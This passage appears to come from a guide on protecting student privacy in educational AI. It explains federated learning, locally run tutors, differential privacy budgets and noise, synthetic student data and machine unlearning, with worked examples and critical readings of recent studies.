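Training one model across schools can be much more accurate than averaging models that each school has trained separately. In *Federated Item Response Models*, Zhou, Luo and Ji (2025) studied item response theory, a statistical method used in many exams. It estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones. At each step, every school calculates how its own students' answers would change the estimates and sends only the totals. Added together, these totals give exactly the same result as pooling the answers, and in simulations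 with ten schools the final estimates almost matched those of standard software on pooled data. When the researchers instead fitted each school separately and averaged the results, errors were often 10 to 100 times larger with 50 students per school. They warn that someone may still be able to infer individual answers from the totals, and they offer a second version that adds noise.

Some schools may not need a shared model. *Safeguarding Privacy* (Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by van Haastrecht and colleagues, in which federated models did as well as centrally trained ones, but models that each institution trained alone also remained competitive with up to 20 participants. A school should try training its own model first, because it then sends no model updates to anyone.

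A small group of universities can also send the code to the data. In *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026), researchers at three universities wrote programs to predict which students would leave one of those universities. They worked with made-up records in the same format as the real ones. Staff at the university that owned the data then reviewed each program, ran it on 720 real records and returned summary results.

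The three teams got very similar results, but their models found only 37% to 42% of the students who left. Fields and colleagues suggest this approach for groups of two to ten institutions, where someone can realistically check every program. The study shows that outsiders can work on data they never see, but because all the records came from one university, it doesn't show whether combining several universities' data improves prediction.

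### Data that should perhaps not exist

Federation by student is better suited to data created on the student's own device, such as webcam video. Bodonhelyi and colleagues used it to detect boredom, disengagement and wandering attention from students' faces and eye movements. On four of five datasets, models trained with FedAvg had higher F1 scores than those trained centrally. On the largest dataset, the FedAvg model scored 57.4%, compared with 51.4% for the centrally trained model.

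The results varied a lot between runs, and the score for boredom was 26.2%, compared with 25.2% for chance. The whole experiment also ran on a central server with simulated devices. It clearly shows only that federation doesn't have to ruin such a model.

It is unclear whether a school should want a tutor that detects boredom from video. If the tutor tells a teacher that Ana looked bored at 10:40, that report exposes her even if the video never leaves her tablet. Federated learning limits the exposure that training causes, but it can't prevent harm from an inference the system has already shared.

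### Check what "federated" means

Vendors and researchers also use the word "federated" for systems that send student data to outside companies. *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Boyapati, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three commercial language models to estimate a student's mastery. The system adds random noise to each estimate before combining them, which is meant to protect the published scores. But the student's answers go to all three model providers, any of which may log them.

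Boyapati and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend locally hosted models to anyone who needs stronger protection. A buyer who reads only the title could easily miss it and buy a system that sends Ana's work to three companies instead of one.

Even real federated learning gives no formal privacy guarantee on its own. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but does not limit what someone could learn from their total or from the finished model. To limit that, a developer has to add noise, as in differential privacy.

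### Tutors that run on the device or in the school

Federated training also doesn't protect the message Ana types tonight if the tutor sends it to a language model on a company's server. To keep her message off that server, the language model has to run on her device or on a computer in the school. This requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

*LLMersion* (2026) describes a language tutor that runs entirely on a home device. The learner's data never reach a shared model, so nobody has to remove them from one later. *NuPaD* (2026), a proposal for a physics tutor on a laptop or university workstation, argues that small, well-adapted models are good enough for the subject. In *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025) built a biology tutor that looks up course material and answers without an internet connection.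 They presented it as a feasibility demonstration and said it needed better retrieval and testing.

*Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala, 2025) compared eight small open models with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. With good prompts and the right course material to draw on, the small models could match the quality of GPT-4o's answers.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days*, used a larger open model that still fits on one consumer graphics card. On a graduate applied mathematics exam, it scored 74% when it could look up course material and 90% when a second component also guided its reasoning. Non-experts set up the system in three person-days. The scores come from a single exam, and a tutor that can solve the problems may still explain them badly.

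In *ConvoLearn* (2026), thirty-one teachers rated short tutoring conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. A small open model trained on tutoring dialogues averaged 3.49, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.56 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.82. The gap between the open model and Claude could be due to chance, but Gemini was clearly better.

Another program played the student in these conversations, and the commercial models had only brief instructions. Newer local and commercial models may compare differently. None of these studies measured whether students learn as much from a local tutor as from a commercial one, and a school that switches should check this with its own tests.

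Speed depends on the task and the machine. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts special education plans inside a school's network. It runs on one workstation with a consumer graphics card and typically takes about four minutes per interview. That is fast enough for a document that a teacher will review later, but far too slow for a conversation. An AI tutor's replies are much shorter, but a whole class may be waiting for them. If 30 students asked questions at once and a workstation answered them one at a time, taking ten seconds per reply, the last student would wait five minutes.

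Running the tutor locally also means the school, rather than a vendor, has to install updates, back up the learner profiles and keep intruders out, and many schools have no staff for this. If each student's records are kept on a tablet at home, one theft exposes only one child, but a sibling may be able to read Ana's messages. A school server is easier to manage, but its administrators can probably read every student's messages.

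A school can test a vendor's claim that the tutor runs locally by disconnecting the device from the internet and asking the tutor a question. If the tutor can't answer, the model is running somewhere else. If it can, the school should reconnect the device and use the inspection proxy to check whether the app then sends the stored conversation, because a tutor can run locally and still upload its logs.

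## Add noise or release synthetic data

A school that keeps every record on its own server may still publish class averages, share a trained model or give researchers a dataset, and each of these can reveal something about a student. The school can limit this by adding random noise, so that no single student's data can change the result much. It can also release synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records. The right kind of noise mathematically guarantees a limit on how much one student's data can affect the result, but synthetic data have this guarantee only if the developer used such noise to build the generator.

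### What ε bounds

*Differential privacy* compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one student's data. M is a program with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a result. It is differentially private with a privacy budget of ε if, for every set of possible results T,

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Any result is therefore at most e^ε times as likely with Ana's data as with another student's data instead. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10.

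The factor limits how much an outsider can learn about whether Ana took part. If the outsider starts with a 50% belief that her record is in the dataset, a result with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 2.7 / 3.7, or 73%. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%. In *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy*, Liu, Shakya and colleagues (2025) repeat a common rule of thumb for machine learning, that an ε of up to 1 gives strong privacy and one between 1 and 10 is a reasonable balance. At the upper end of that range, the guarantee alone provides almost no protection, although real attacks usually reveal much less than the limit allows.

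Many training methods use a weaker version with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. δ has to be very small. With 3,000 students and δ = 0.001, a program could publish each student's full record with a probability of one in a thousand and still meet the definition, exposing about three students on average.

The guarantee covers only what someone could learn from the inclusion of Ana's own data. If a study finds that students who skip homework struggle with fractions, a teacher who knows that Ana skips homework can infer that she struggles with fractions, whether or not Ana was in the study.

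The protection ε describes also depends on whether "one student's data" means everything about the student or a single answer. If ε is 0.1 for each answer, the total ε could reach 2 for a student with 20 answers and 20 for Ana, who has 200. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, reject protection by single event because it protects some people less than others. An ε is not much use to a buyer who doesn't know whether it covers a student or an answer.

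### Noise on a class average

The simplest way to get the guarantee for a number is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise whose typical size, called the scale, is

scale = sensitivity / ε

*Sensitivity* is the most that one student's data can change the result. Each student's success rate lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one student in a class of 30 can change the class's mean success rate by at most 1/30, or 0.033.

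| Students | ε | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.00033 |

The average error equals the scale, and about one result in twenty is off by more than three times the scale. If Ana's class has a true success rate of 0.64, the first setting gives a result about 3 percentage points off on average, which a head teacher could accept. The second is off by 33 points on average, which makes it useless. For a district of 3,000 students, the noise at ε = 1 is too small to notice. Noise therefore works much better for districts than for classes, and Liu and colleagues warn that differential privacy works badly with fewer than 50 records.

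Budgets add up when a school releases several results about the same students. A dashboard that shows a new class average every week for 40 weeks, with ε = 1 each time, has a total budget of 40. Keeping the total at 1 leaves only 0.025 for each week. The noise scale for a class of 30 then becomes 0.033 / 0.025 = 1.33, which is more than the range of the success rate. The noise scale for the district would be 0.013.

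Each answer with fresh noise has to count against the privacy budget. If a system answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and get very close to the true figure. A system should therefore save the first noisy answer and repeat it, which uses no more of the budget. Rounding a noisy result, or lowering 1.07 to 1 when 1 is the highest possible value, doesn't use any either.

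### Three places to add noise

Adding noise to answers before they leave a student's device protects the student even from the company that collects the data. For each answer, Ana's tablet could report the true result, right or wrong, with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), and otherwise report the opposite. With ε = 1 for each answer, it would flip about 27% of them. The company can't tell which of Ana's answers were flipped, but it knows the rate and can correct for it in an average. If 60% of answers are reported as right, the true share p satisfies 0.73p + 0.27(1 − p) = 0.60, so p is about 72%.

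Noise during training lets the company use exact answers but limits what the finished model can reveal. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples. For each one, calculate its gradient, the list of changes to the model's parameters that would best reduce the error on that example.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
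3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to each number, and divide by the size of the batch.
4. Update the model, record how much of the budget the step used, and repeat.

Clipping sets the sensitivity, because no example can move the total by more than C. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the privacy budget. The privacy loss it calculates is usually much lower than the sum of the losses from each training step, partly because each example is in only some of the batches. To protect each student rather than each answer, the developer has to clip everything from one student together. Federated learning makes this fairly easy, since each tablet already sends one update for all its answers.

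A developer can't make the noise very small and still promise strong protection. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied training that passes through the data once in M updates. They proved that unless the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), the strongest possible attacker has a large advantage. With 1,000 updates, the threshold is 0.27. Below it, that attacker can achieve a leakage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of at least 0.45. With a million updates, the threshold falls only to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at these levels already reduced accuracy considerably.

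The attacker in this proof sees every noisy update, whereas a classmate sees only the finished tutor. The proof therefore limits what a developer can guarantee, but it doesn't predict what a classmate could find out. Ertan and van Dijk also note that developers usually shuffle the data and divide it into equal batches, but calculate the privacy budget, ε, as if they had drawn each batch independently. Shuffling has weaker provable protection, so the reported ε may be too low.

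The third option is to train a model normally and add noise to its predictions. The model itself has no protection, so the company can't publish it. Every query also uses more of the privacy budget, as Parsarad and Wagner (2025) point out in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*. A tutor that makes 50 predictions a day for 200 school days, with ε = 0.01 each, reaches a total ε of 100.

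### Why a tutor's reply to its own student is a hard case

Differential privacy requires a result to stay nearly the same when one student's data change. This conflicts with personalisation, because a student's next exercise should depend on what that student got wrong.

Suppose a tutor can either repeat fractions or move on. With ε = 1, each choice can be at most 2.7 times as likely for a student who needs more practice as for one who doesn't, so the highest accuracy the tutor can guarantee for both students is 73%. Adding noise to the input also reduces accuracy. If Ana's tablet randomly flips 27% of her answers, a reported right answer raises her estimated mastery from 0.4 to only 0.60, compared with 0.775 without the noise.

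The sensible solution is to use Ana's exact answers for her own exercises and add noise only to what other people receive. In knowledge tracing, a developer could add noise while fitting the prior, slip, guess and learning rates to data from thousands of students, and Ana's tablet could then apply those rates to her exact answers. Her data would hardly affect other students' tutors. But this privacy guarantee wouldn't cover her teacher's dashboard or the vendor's copy of her profile, which still need access limits and deletion dates.

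Boyapati and colleagues added Laplace noise to each student's mastery scores in a system that combines three commercial language models. On four skills from ASSISTments, the average error was 0.2064 without noise, 0.2068 with ε = 2, 0.2232 with ε = 1 and 0.2499 with ε = 0.5. One of the models on its own, without noise, had an error of 0.2410, so the combined system did worse than that model at ε = 0.5, the strongest privacy setting tested.

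The figure for ε = 2 is hard to believe. The paper gives the noise scale as the number of skills divided by ε, which is 4/2 = 2, for scores that lie between 0 and 1. About 61% of draws at that scale are larger than 1 in size, enough to push any score to 0 or 1. Averaging three models removes only part of this noise, and the system's fixed correction for each model's usual bias can't cancel random noise. Without that correction, the error at ε = 2 was 0.2999, which is closer to what this much noise should produce. Buyers have reason to ask what noise scale the software actually uses.

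The guarantee also covers only the published scores, not the answers that the system sends to the model providers.

### The DEFLA experiment

Liu, Shakya and colleagues tested all three placements on student data. Their framework, DEFLA, guides a developer through deciding whether differential privacy suits the problem, building a threat model, choosing a placement, measuring the results and explaining the protection to students. They demonstrated it on more than 30,000 records from the Open University, using a logistic regression to predict whether a student would pass a course.

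They added noise to the input data before training. For the training stage, they added noise to the function the model minimises, a technique older than DP-SGD. For the predictions, they used PATE, in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote and the system adds noise to the vote count before announcing a winner. They tried privacy budgets from 0.01 to 10,000 in tenfold steps and ran a membership inference attack on each version.

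Adding noise to the input reduced accuracy least, which surprised Liu and colleagues because earlier work had found that noise did less damage when added later in the process. Noise added to the predictions reduced accuracy most at the smallest privacy budget (ε), but the loss soon fell to nearly zero as the budget grew. Noise added during training gave erratic results until ε reached 10 and was the worst choice overall. They concluded that adding noise to the predictions with ε = 0.1 gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

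The leakage results support this choice much less. With noise on the predictions, leakage rose with ε and levelled off at about 0.02. With noise in the training, it was about 0.02 at the *strongest* setting and fluctuated around zero at weaker settings. With noise on the input, it was mostly negative, meaning the attack flagged non-members more often than members.

A leakage of 0.02 is barely better than guessing, and it stayed this low even at ε = 10,000, where the noise offers practically no protection. The attack would probably have found very little even without noise, because a simple model trained on thousands of students doesn't memorise much about any of them. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown a benefit from adding noise. The guarantee still matters because it covers stronger attacks, but these measurements can't show that it made the students safer.

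The experiment also counted how many members the attack correctly flagged, and this number was highest with noise added to the input. The count is misleading on its own because an attack that flags everyone would find every member without distinguishing members from non-members.

The recommended setting doesn't fit the researchers' own scenario either. In it, a university publishes the trained model, the predictions and a dataset with the names removed. Adding noise to the predictions would protect only the predictions, so anyone could still look for Ana in the published dataset.

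### Noise affects some users more than others

Parsarad and Wagner used the MovieLens and Yelp datasets to measure how unevenly noise affects users of film and local business recommenders. They trained four kinds of model with DP-SGD and again with noise added to the input, then scored the top ten recommendations on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

The results depended heavily on the model. A neural recommender trained with DP-SGD lost less than 10% of its ranking quality at a privacy budget of about 1. Two simpler models based on matrix factorisation lost more. A variational autoencoder was the most sensitive to noise. On Yelp, where each user had rated few businesses, it did badly even without noise.

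Users with unusual tastes got the worst recommendations under every model. Parsarad and Wagner call users "niche" if fewer than half of the items they rated are among the most popular 20%. With the neural model and DP-SGD, these users' scores were about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while users with mixed tastes reached about 0.7. Weaker privacy did little for niche users, whose scores soon stopped improving as ε rose. Reducing the noise mainly improved recommendations of popular items.

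With strong noise in training, the models stopped favouring popular items and sometimes showed too many unpopular ones. Parsarad and Wagner explain that the models had become worse at telling the two apart. This sometimes made the recommendations look fairer, but showing everyone unpopular films at random doesn't help a person with unusual tastes.

The closest equivalent in a tutoring system is a student who makes rare mistakes, such as one who reads fractions correctly but misunderstands the English around them. Few other students make that mistake, so the data contains little evidence of it, and clipping and noise can hide what there is. The study did not test this on students, so a school should ask for the system's accuracy for each group of students, with and without noise.

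The privacy budgets in the study also apply to single ratings, not whole users. The average MovieLens user had about 138 ratings, so at ε = 1 that person's full history is much less protected than any one rating. The same ε may not give equal protection under the two methods. Training with DP-SGD can also be slow. One pass through the Yelp data took the neural model 28 seconds without noise and 21 minutes with DP-SGD, although on MovieLens the time rose only from 70 to 107 seconds.

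### How to generate students who don't exist

A synthetic dataset replaces real students' records with invented ones. Ideally, the invented records keep the overall patterns in the real data, such as the link between attendance and marks, but no row describes a real student.

A program can generate a synthetic table in several ways. The statistical *copula* method keeps the distribution of each column and models how the columns vary together. *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals* (2026) describes a copula method for student data that needs much less computing than competing methods and already runs on a real learning platform. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate rows and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A developer can also turn each row into text, such as "age is 12, home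 language is Portuguese", train a language model on that text and use it to generate new rows.

The Bergen group has compared several of these methods. In *Scaling While Privacy Preserving*, Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2024) reported that synthetic data could support predictions about as well as real data while preserving privacy. In *Creating Artificial Students that Never Existed*, Khalil, Vadiee and colleagues (2025) found that small language models such as GPT-2 were a workable alternative to CTGAN, a widely used adversarial network for generating tabular data, and sometimes outperformed it. They measured how closely the synthetic students resembled the real ones and how well the data supported predictions, but they did not measure privacy. Close resemblance makes synthetic data more useful for research, but it may also reveal information about real students.

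In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) tested five synthetic data generators on data from 395 maths students at a Portuguese secondary school, 5,550 Open University students and 21,792 American law students. They trained models on the synthetic data to predict who would pass, then tested them on real students. Among the generators, ADSGAN is designed to make individuals harder to identify, PATEGAN is differentially private with ε = 1, DECAF is designed to remove unfair patterns, and DistilGPT2 is a small language model.

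| Training data | AUC, maths | AUC, Open University | AUC, law | Fairness, law | Privacy score, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.87 | – |
| ADSGAN | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| CTGAN | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| DECAF | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| PATEGAN | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

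With ADSGAN and CTGAN, AUC stayed within 0.05 of the real-data result on all three datasets. PATEGAN, the only generator with a formal privacy guarantee, had a far larger drop in AUC and was close to chance on the two larger datasets. The researchers generated each synthetic dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

Liu and colleagues say that DECAF balanced privacy and fairness best, but bad data can raise both scores. The privacy score combines resistance to membership inference and a measure of k-anonymity with two measures of how far the synthetic table is from the real one. A table of random numbers would score well on both distance measures. The fairness score measures how similar a model's errors are across groups (racial groups in the law data). A model that guesses makes similar errors for every group, so PATEGAN's fairness score of 0.90 means little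 when its AUC of 0.57 is close to chance.

The researchers also found that standard methods for correcting unfairness improved synthetic data more than real data. On the law data, one method raised the fairness of CTGAN's synthetic data by 21.5%, from 0.75 to about 0.91, and that of the real data by 5.7%, from 0.87 to about 0.92. The larger gain only brought the synthetic data roughly level with the real data.

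### Why synthetic data can still expose a student

A generator trained on real students' records can reveal too much about one of them. In the class table from Ana's school, she is the only girl who speaks Portuguese at home, and her mastery of word problems is 0.31. A generator trained on that table therefore has only one example of such a student. If it produces a row for a 12-year-old Portuguese-speaking girl with a score of 0.32, a classmate who reads that synthetic row learns nearly as much about Ana as from her real one.

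Checking for exact copies would miss this row. An outsider can also run membership inference against the generator by checking whether it produces unusually many rows close to one person's record. The privacy scores in the Bergen table cover only particular tests of five generators, so a different attack could reveal more. PATEGAN's guarantee limits what such an attack could reveal, even though its privacy score on the law data tied for the lowest.

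Ito and colleagues developed a way for schools to get this guarantee without training a generator. The school calculates statistics such as counts and means and adds noise to them. Several language models receive the noisy statistics and a description of the data, and each writes a program that generates synthetic student records. The school pools these records and takes a sample. Because the language models receive no real records, the synthetic records have the same guarantee as the statistics. On three years of data from a lower-secondary school, the method did about as well as a specially trained neural generator and took much less engineering.

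The synthetic data still wasn't good enough to draw conclusions from. Ito and colleagues asked four researchers to analyse synthetic student data and then check their findings against the real data. On average, only 36% of the findings held up. Four researchers are too few for a precise estimate, but if anyone had published findings from the synthetic data without checking them, most would probably have been wrong.

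The method therefore has a second stage, in which researchers can request a check on the real data, for instance before publishing. A researcher writes and debugs an analysis on the synthetic students and sends the code to the school, which runs it on the real records and returns only summary results. The school adds no noise to these results, because noise could distort the check, so the guarantee no longer covers the whole process. Ito and colleagues measured the extra leakage with membership inference and found it moderate, but their measure doesn't cover attempts to reconstruct whole records. A school that uses this method should limit how many analyses it runs and check each result before releasing it.

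## Delete records and remove their influence from the model

Ana's family moves to another city, and her parents ask the platform to delete everything about her. Noise and synthetic data don't help here, because they limit what other people can learn while the vendor keeps its own records. The vendor has to find and delete every copy of her profile, and remove her influence from the models already trained on her answers. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

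### What has to go

A family's right to demand deletion depends on the law, and a school may have to keep some records, such as final marks. For all other records, the checklist is much the same whether a student leaves or a parent asks for deletion.

| What must go | Where it tends to survive | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, timings and messages | Spreadsheets and analytics tables that staff exported | Search every store for the account number |
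| Logs | Error logs that contain the full text of a prompt | Search the log archive too |
| Backups | Any copy made before the deletion | Restore an old backup on an isolated machine and see whether the vendor's procedure deletes the student again |
| Stored tutor memory | Facts and summaries taken from a deleted conversation | Search each layer of the memory separately |
| Subcontractors' copies | The model provider, analytics companies, support contractors | Get a dated confirmation from each, then request the student's data again |
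| Inferred scores | Teacher dashboards, skills charts, student embeddings | Look up the account number in each system and in the model's own tables |
| Trained parameters | The current model, saved earlier versions, copies on tablets | Ask for a list of every model trained on the data and the date each was deleted |

Once a year, a school can run the full check on an invented student, with a made-up word planted in the student's messages. It can't add such a word to Ana's messages after she has left, so for real students it can search by account number. A subcontractor's confirmation doesn't prove the data was deleted, but a dated one at least records who promised it.

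Backups are easy to overlook when deleting records. Illuminate Education, an American school software company, lost data on more than 10.1 million current and former students after an intruder got in with a former employee's login in late December 2021. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the intruder went undetected for about 13 days and took database backups. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint listed both databases and separate file storage that held students' data. Deleting a student's records from the live database alone would have left the other copies in place.

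Vendors rarely edit backups, because changing one student's data can damage the whole file. It is more practical to let each backup expire on a fixed date and keep a list of deleted accounts. Anyone who restores a backup then deletes those students' records again before using the data. If a platform deletes messages after 28 days and keeps backups for 90, a message can survive for up to 118 days, and the vendor should give parents that figure.

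### Why deleting a row doesn't change a trained model

Training uses students' answers to adjust the numbers in a model, and deleting the answers later does not change those numbers. Suppose a platform has 1,000 answers on a fractions skill, of which 640 are right, and its model stores a success rate of 0.64. Ana gave 20 of the answers and got 8 right. If the platform deletes her records, the stored rate stays at 0.64 until someone recalculates it without her answers as 632/980, or about 0.645.

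This case is easy because the platform can subtract Ana's 8 and 20 from its totals. An ordinary neural network has no such totals. Each training step starts from the numbers the previous step produced, so Ana's answers affect what the model later learns from other students' answers. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) explains that someone who can query the model can often still recover information about a deleted record, for instance through membership inference.

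### What each way of forgetting costs

| Method | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole model | High, but one run can cover many requests | Complete, if the vendor also deletes old versions |
| Retrain one partition | Lower for occasional requests, with more models to maintain | Complete, if each student's influence stays in one partition |
| Adjust the model, with a proof | Usually less than retraining, though the noise can reduce accuracy | A mathematical limit, if the proof covers that kind of model |
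| Adjust the model, without a proof | Often the lowest | None, although tests can reveal failures |

Full retraining starts from random values and uses everyone's records except Ana's. It is the benchmark for every other method. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that retraining an image model takes 8 to 10 hours for one request and 80 to 100 hours for ten separate requests. A vendor can avoid most of that time by collecting requests and retraining once a month. Many knowledge-tracing models are small enough that retraining them probably isn't a serious expense. Retraining a large language model from scratch would be expensive, which is a good reason not to train one on students' messages.

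In SISA, the usual partitioned method, the vendor divides the students into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' predictions. When Ana leaves, the vendor retrains only her group's model. It must also discard any saved versions of that model made after her records entered the training, as *MobText-SISA* (2025) specifies. In *IDSISA*'s comparison, SISA took about 2.4 hours for one deletion request and 15.4 hours for ten.

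The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, give the expected number of groups that need retraining after B deletions from S groups:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^B)

With 20 groups, deleting one record affects one group, deleting 10 affects about 8, and deleting 60 affects about 19. If the vendor scattered Ana's 200 answers at random, deleting her data alone would affect practically every group, so each student's records have to stay in the same group.

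A vendor could go further and train a separate model for each group of students due to leave in the same year. Each summer it would delete the leavers' model, with no retraining. But each model would learn from a single age group, so the vendor would have to test whether predictions got worse.

A second survey titled *SoK*, this one on unlearning, explains that using more groups reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves less data for each model and more models to maintain. The method in *IDSISA* tries to recover some accuracy by letting the models learn from one another. Ana's influence can then spread beyond her group, so removing it completely requires further retraining in the other groups.

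Tavory and colleagues avoid most retraining by building a model largely from totals. They train a fixed part of the model on a random sample of the records, typically 1% or less, and correct its predictions with sums and counts computed from all the records. To delete a record, the vendor subtracts its contribution from those totals, but if the record was in the sample, the vendor has to rebuild the model.

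Deleting one record is unlikely to require a rebuild, but deleting all of a student's records probably will. A 0.5% sample has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of including at least one of Ana's 200 answers. A tutoring company would do better to sample whole students rather than individual answers. It would also need the stricter of the two main versions, because the more accurate one deletes only the label (whether Ana was right) and keeps traces of the rest of the record.

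### Adjusting a model without retraining it

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model directly. One method trains it in reverse on Ana's answers, so that it gets worse at predicting them. Another continues training on the other students' answers in the hope that her influence fades. Neither method guarantees that her influence is gone. Certified methods add noise and have a proven limit, ε, on how far the result can differ from a model retrained without her data. This ε works like the one in differential privacy.

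Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested methods for removing deleted records' influence from a model, using membership inference to calculate the smallest ε consistent with the results. Their findings did not contradict the guarantees of two certified methods. On an image model with a random tenth of the records deleted, the smallest ε for both reverse training and continued training was about 80, which is too large to offer meaningful protection.

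The worst result, 142.5, came from a method that does have a proof, based on the Hessian (a measure of the curvature of the model's error as its parameters change). The proof assumes that the error function is convex, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but neural networks' error functions aren't convex. A buyer should therefore ask whether the proof behind a vendor's "certified" method covers the vendor's model.

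An audit that finds little leakage is weaker evidence than one that finds a lot. For one certified method, the audit found almost no leakage even at ε = 100,000, a setting that offers effectively no privacy guarantee. Results also vary between models. Reverse training scored about 80 on images but only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's text.

### How PrivacyCD chooses what to change

*PrivacyCD*, by the team behind the skills-chart attack, adapts approximate unlearning to cognitive diagnosis models. Its method has four steps:

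1. For each parameter, measure how sensitive the model's error is to a small change in it. Do this once with the answers of the students who are leaving and once with everyone else's. Squaring and averaging these sensitivities gives two "importance" scores.
2. Blend the leavers' score with the average for that layer of the network, because a single score can be high by chance: adjusted importance = (1 − β) × own importance + β × layer average.
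3. Select the parameter if its adjusted importance is more than α times its importance for the remaining students.
4. Shrink each selected parameter towards zero by a fraction λ.

Suppose a parameter has an importance of 0.9 for the leavers, its layer averages 0.3, and β is 0.1. The adjusted importance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If the parameter's importance for the remaining students is 0.2 and α is 2, the threshold is 0.4. The adjusted importance is above the threshold, so the method selects the parameter. With λ = 0.5, a selected parameter with a value of 1.2 becomes 0.6.

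The published formula is meant to shrink parameters in proportion to their relative importance, up to a cap. But every α in the experiments was at least 1.3, which puts every selected parameter above the cap, so they all shrink by the same fraction.

The researchers removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the students from models trained on Math1, Math2 (exam answers from 3,911 high school students) and FrcSub. These results are for the removal of 5%. The attacker saw only the model's predictions.

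| | Math1 | Math2 | FrcSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack AUC before unlearning | 0.783 | 0.598 | 0.727 |
| Attack AUC after PrivacyCD | 0.544 | 0.504 | 0.538 |
| Attack AUC after full retraining | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.532 |
| Prediction AUC before | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.863 |
| Prediction AUC after PrivacyCD | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Time saved against retraining | 76% | 94% | 94% |

On Math2, the method came very close to retraining and lost no measurable accuracy. On Math1, it left somewhat more for the attack to find. On FrcSub, it removed the deleted students' influence about as well as retraining, but the share of answers it predicted correctly fell from 80% to 64% when 5% of students were removed. Removing 10% barely changed the predictions, so the drop at 5% may come from a poor choice of settings on a small dataset. *PrivacyCD* doesn't give the retrained models' prediction AUC, which would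 have been the fairest comparison.

The method would save time only if settings chosen once worked for many later deletion requests, which the experiments didn't test. The researchers tried 80 combinations of α, β and λ, and chose partly by how close the attack result came to that of a retrained model. A vendor that had a retrained model for this comparison could use that model instead. If each run on Math2 takes 6% of the retraining time, the whole search would take nearly five times as long as retraining.

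It also worked less well on other designs. On KSCD with Math1, again with 5% of students removed, the attack's AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.76, whereas retraining lowered it to 0.49.

### Three unlearning methods against the skills-chart attack

An attacker who can also see students' mastery scores is harder to stop. Hou and colleagues used their attack to audit three approximate unlearning methods after removing 5% of students. Amnesiac trains in reverse, L-CODEC subtracts the students' influence using an estimate of the Hessian, and SSD shrinks the parameters that matter most to those students' data, much as PrivacyCD does. The table gives the attack's AUC. After full retraining, the AUC was close to 0.5.

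| Model and dataset | No unlearning | Amnesiac | L-CODEC | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCD, Math1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NeuralCD, FrcSub | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KSCD, Math1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| KSCD, FrcSub | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| KaNCD, Math1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| KaNCD, FrcSub | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Amnesiac had almost no effect. SSD left attack AUC above 0.99 on NeuralCD for all three datasets (Math1, Math2 and FrcSub), but brought it close to chance on KaNCD for Math1 and FrcSub. A vendor therefore can't cite a good result on one model as evidence that the method works on another.

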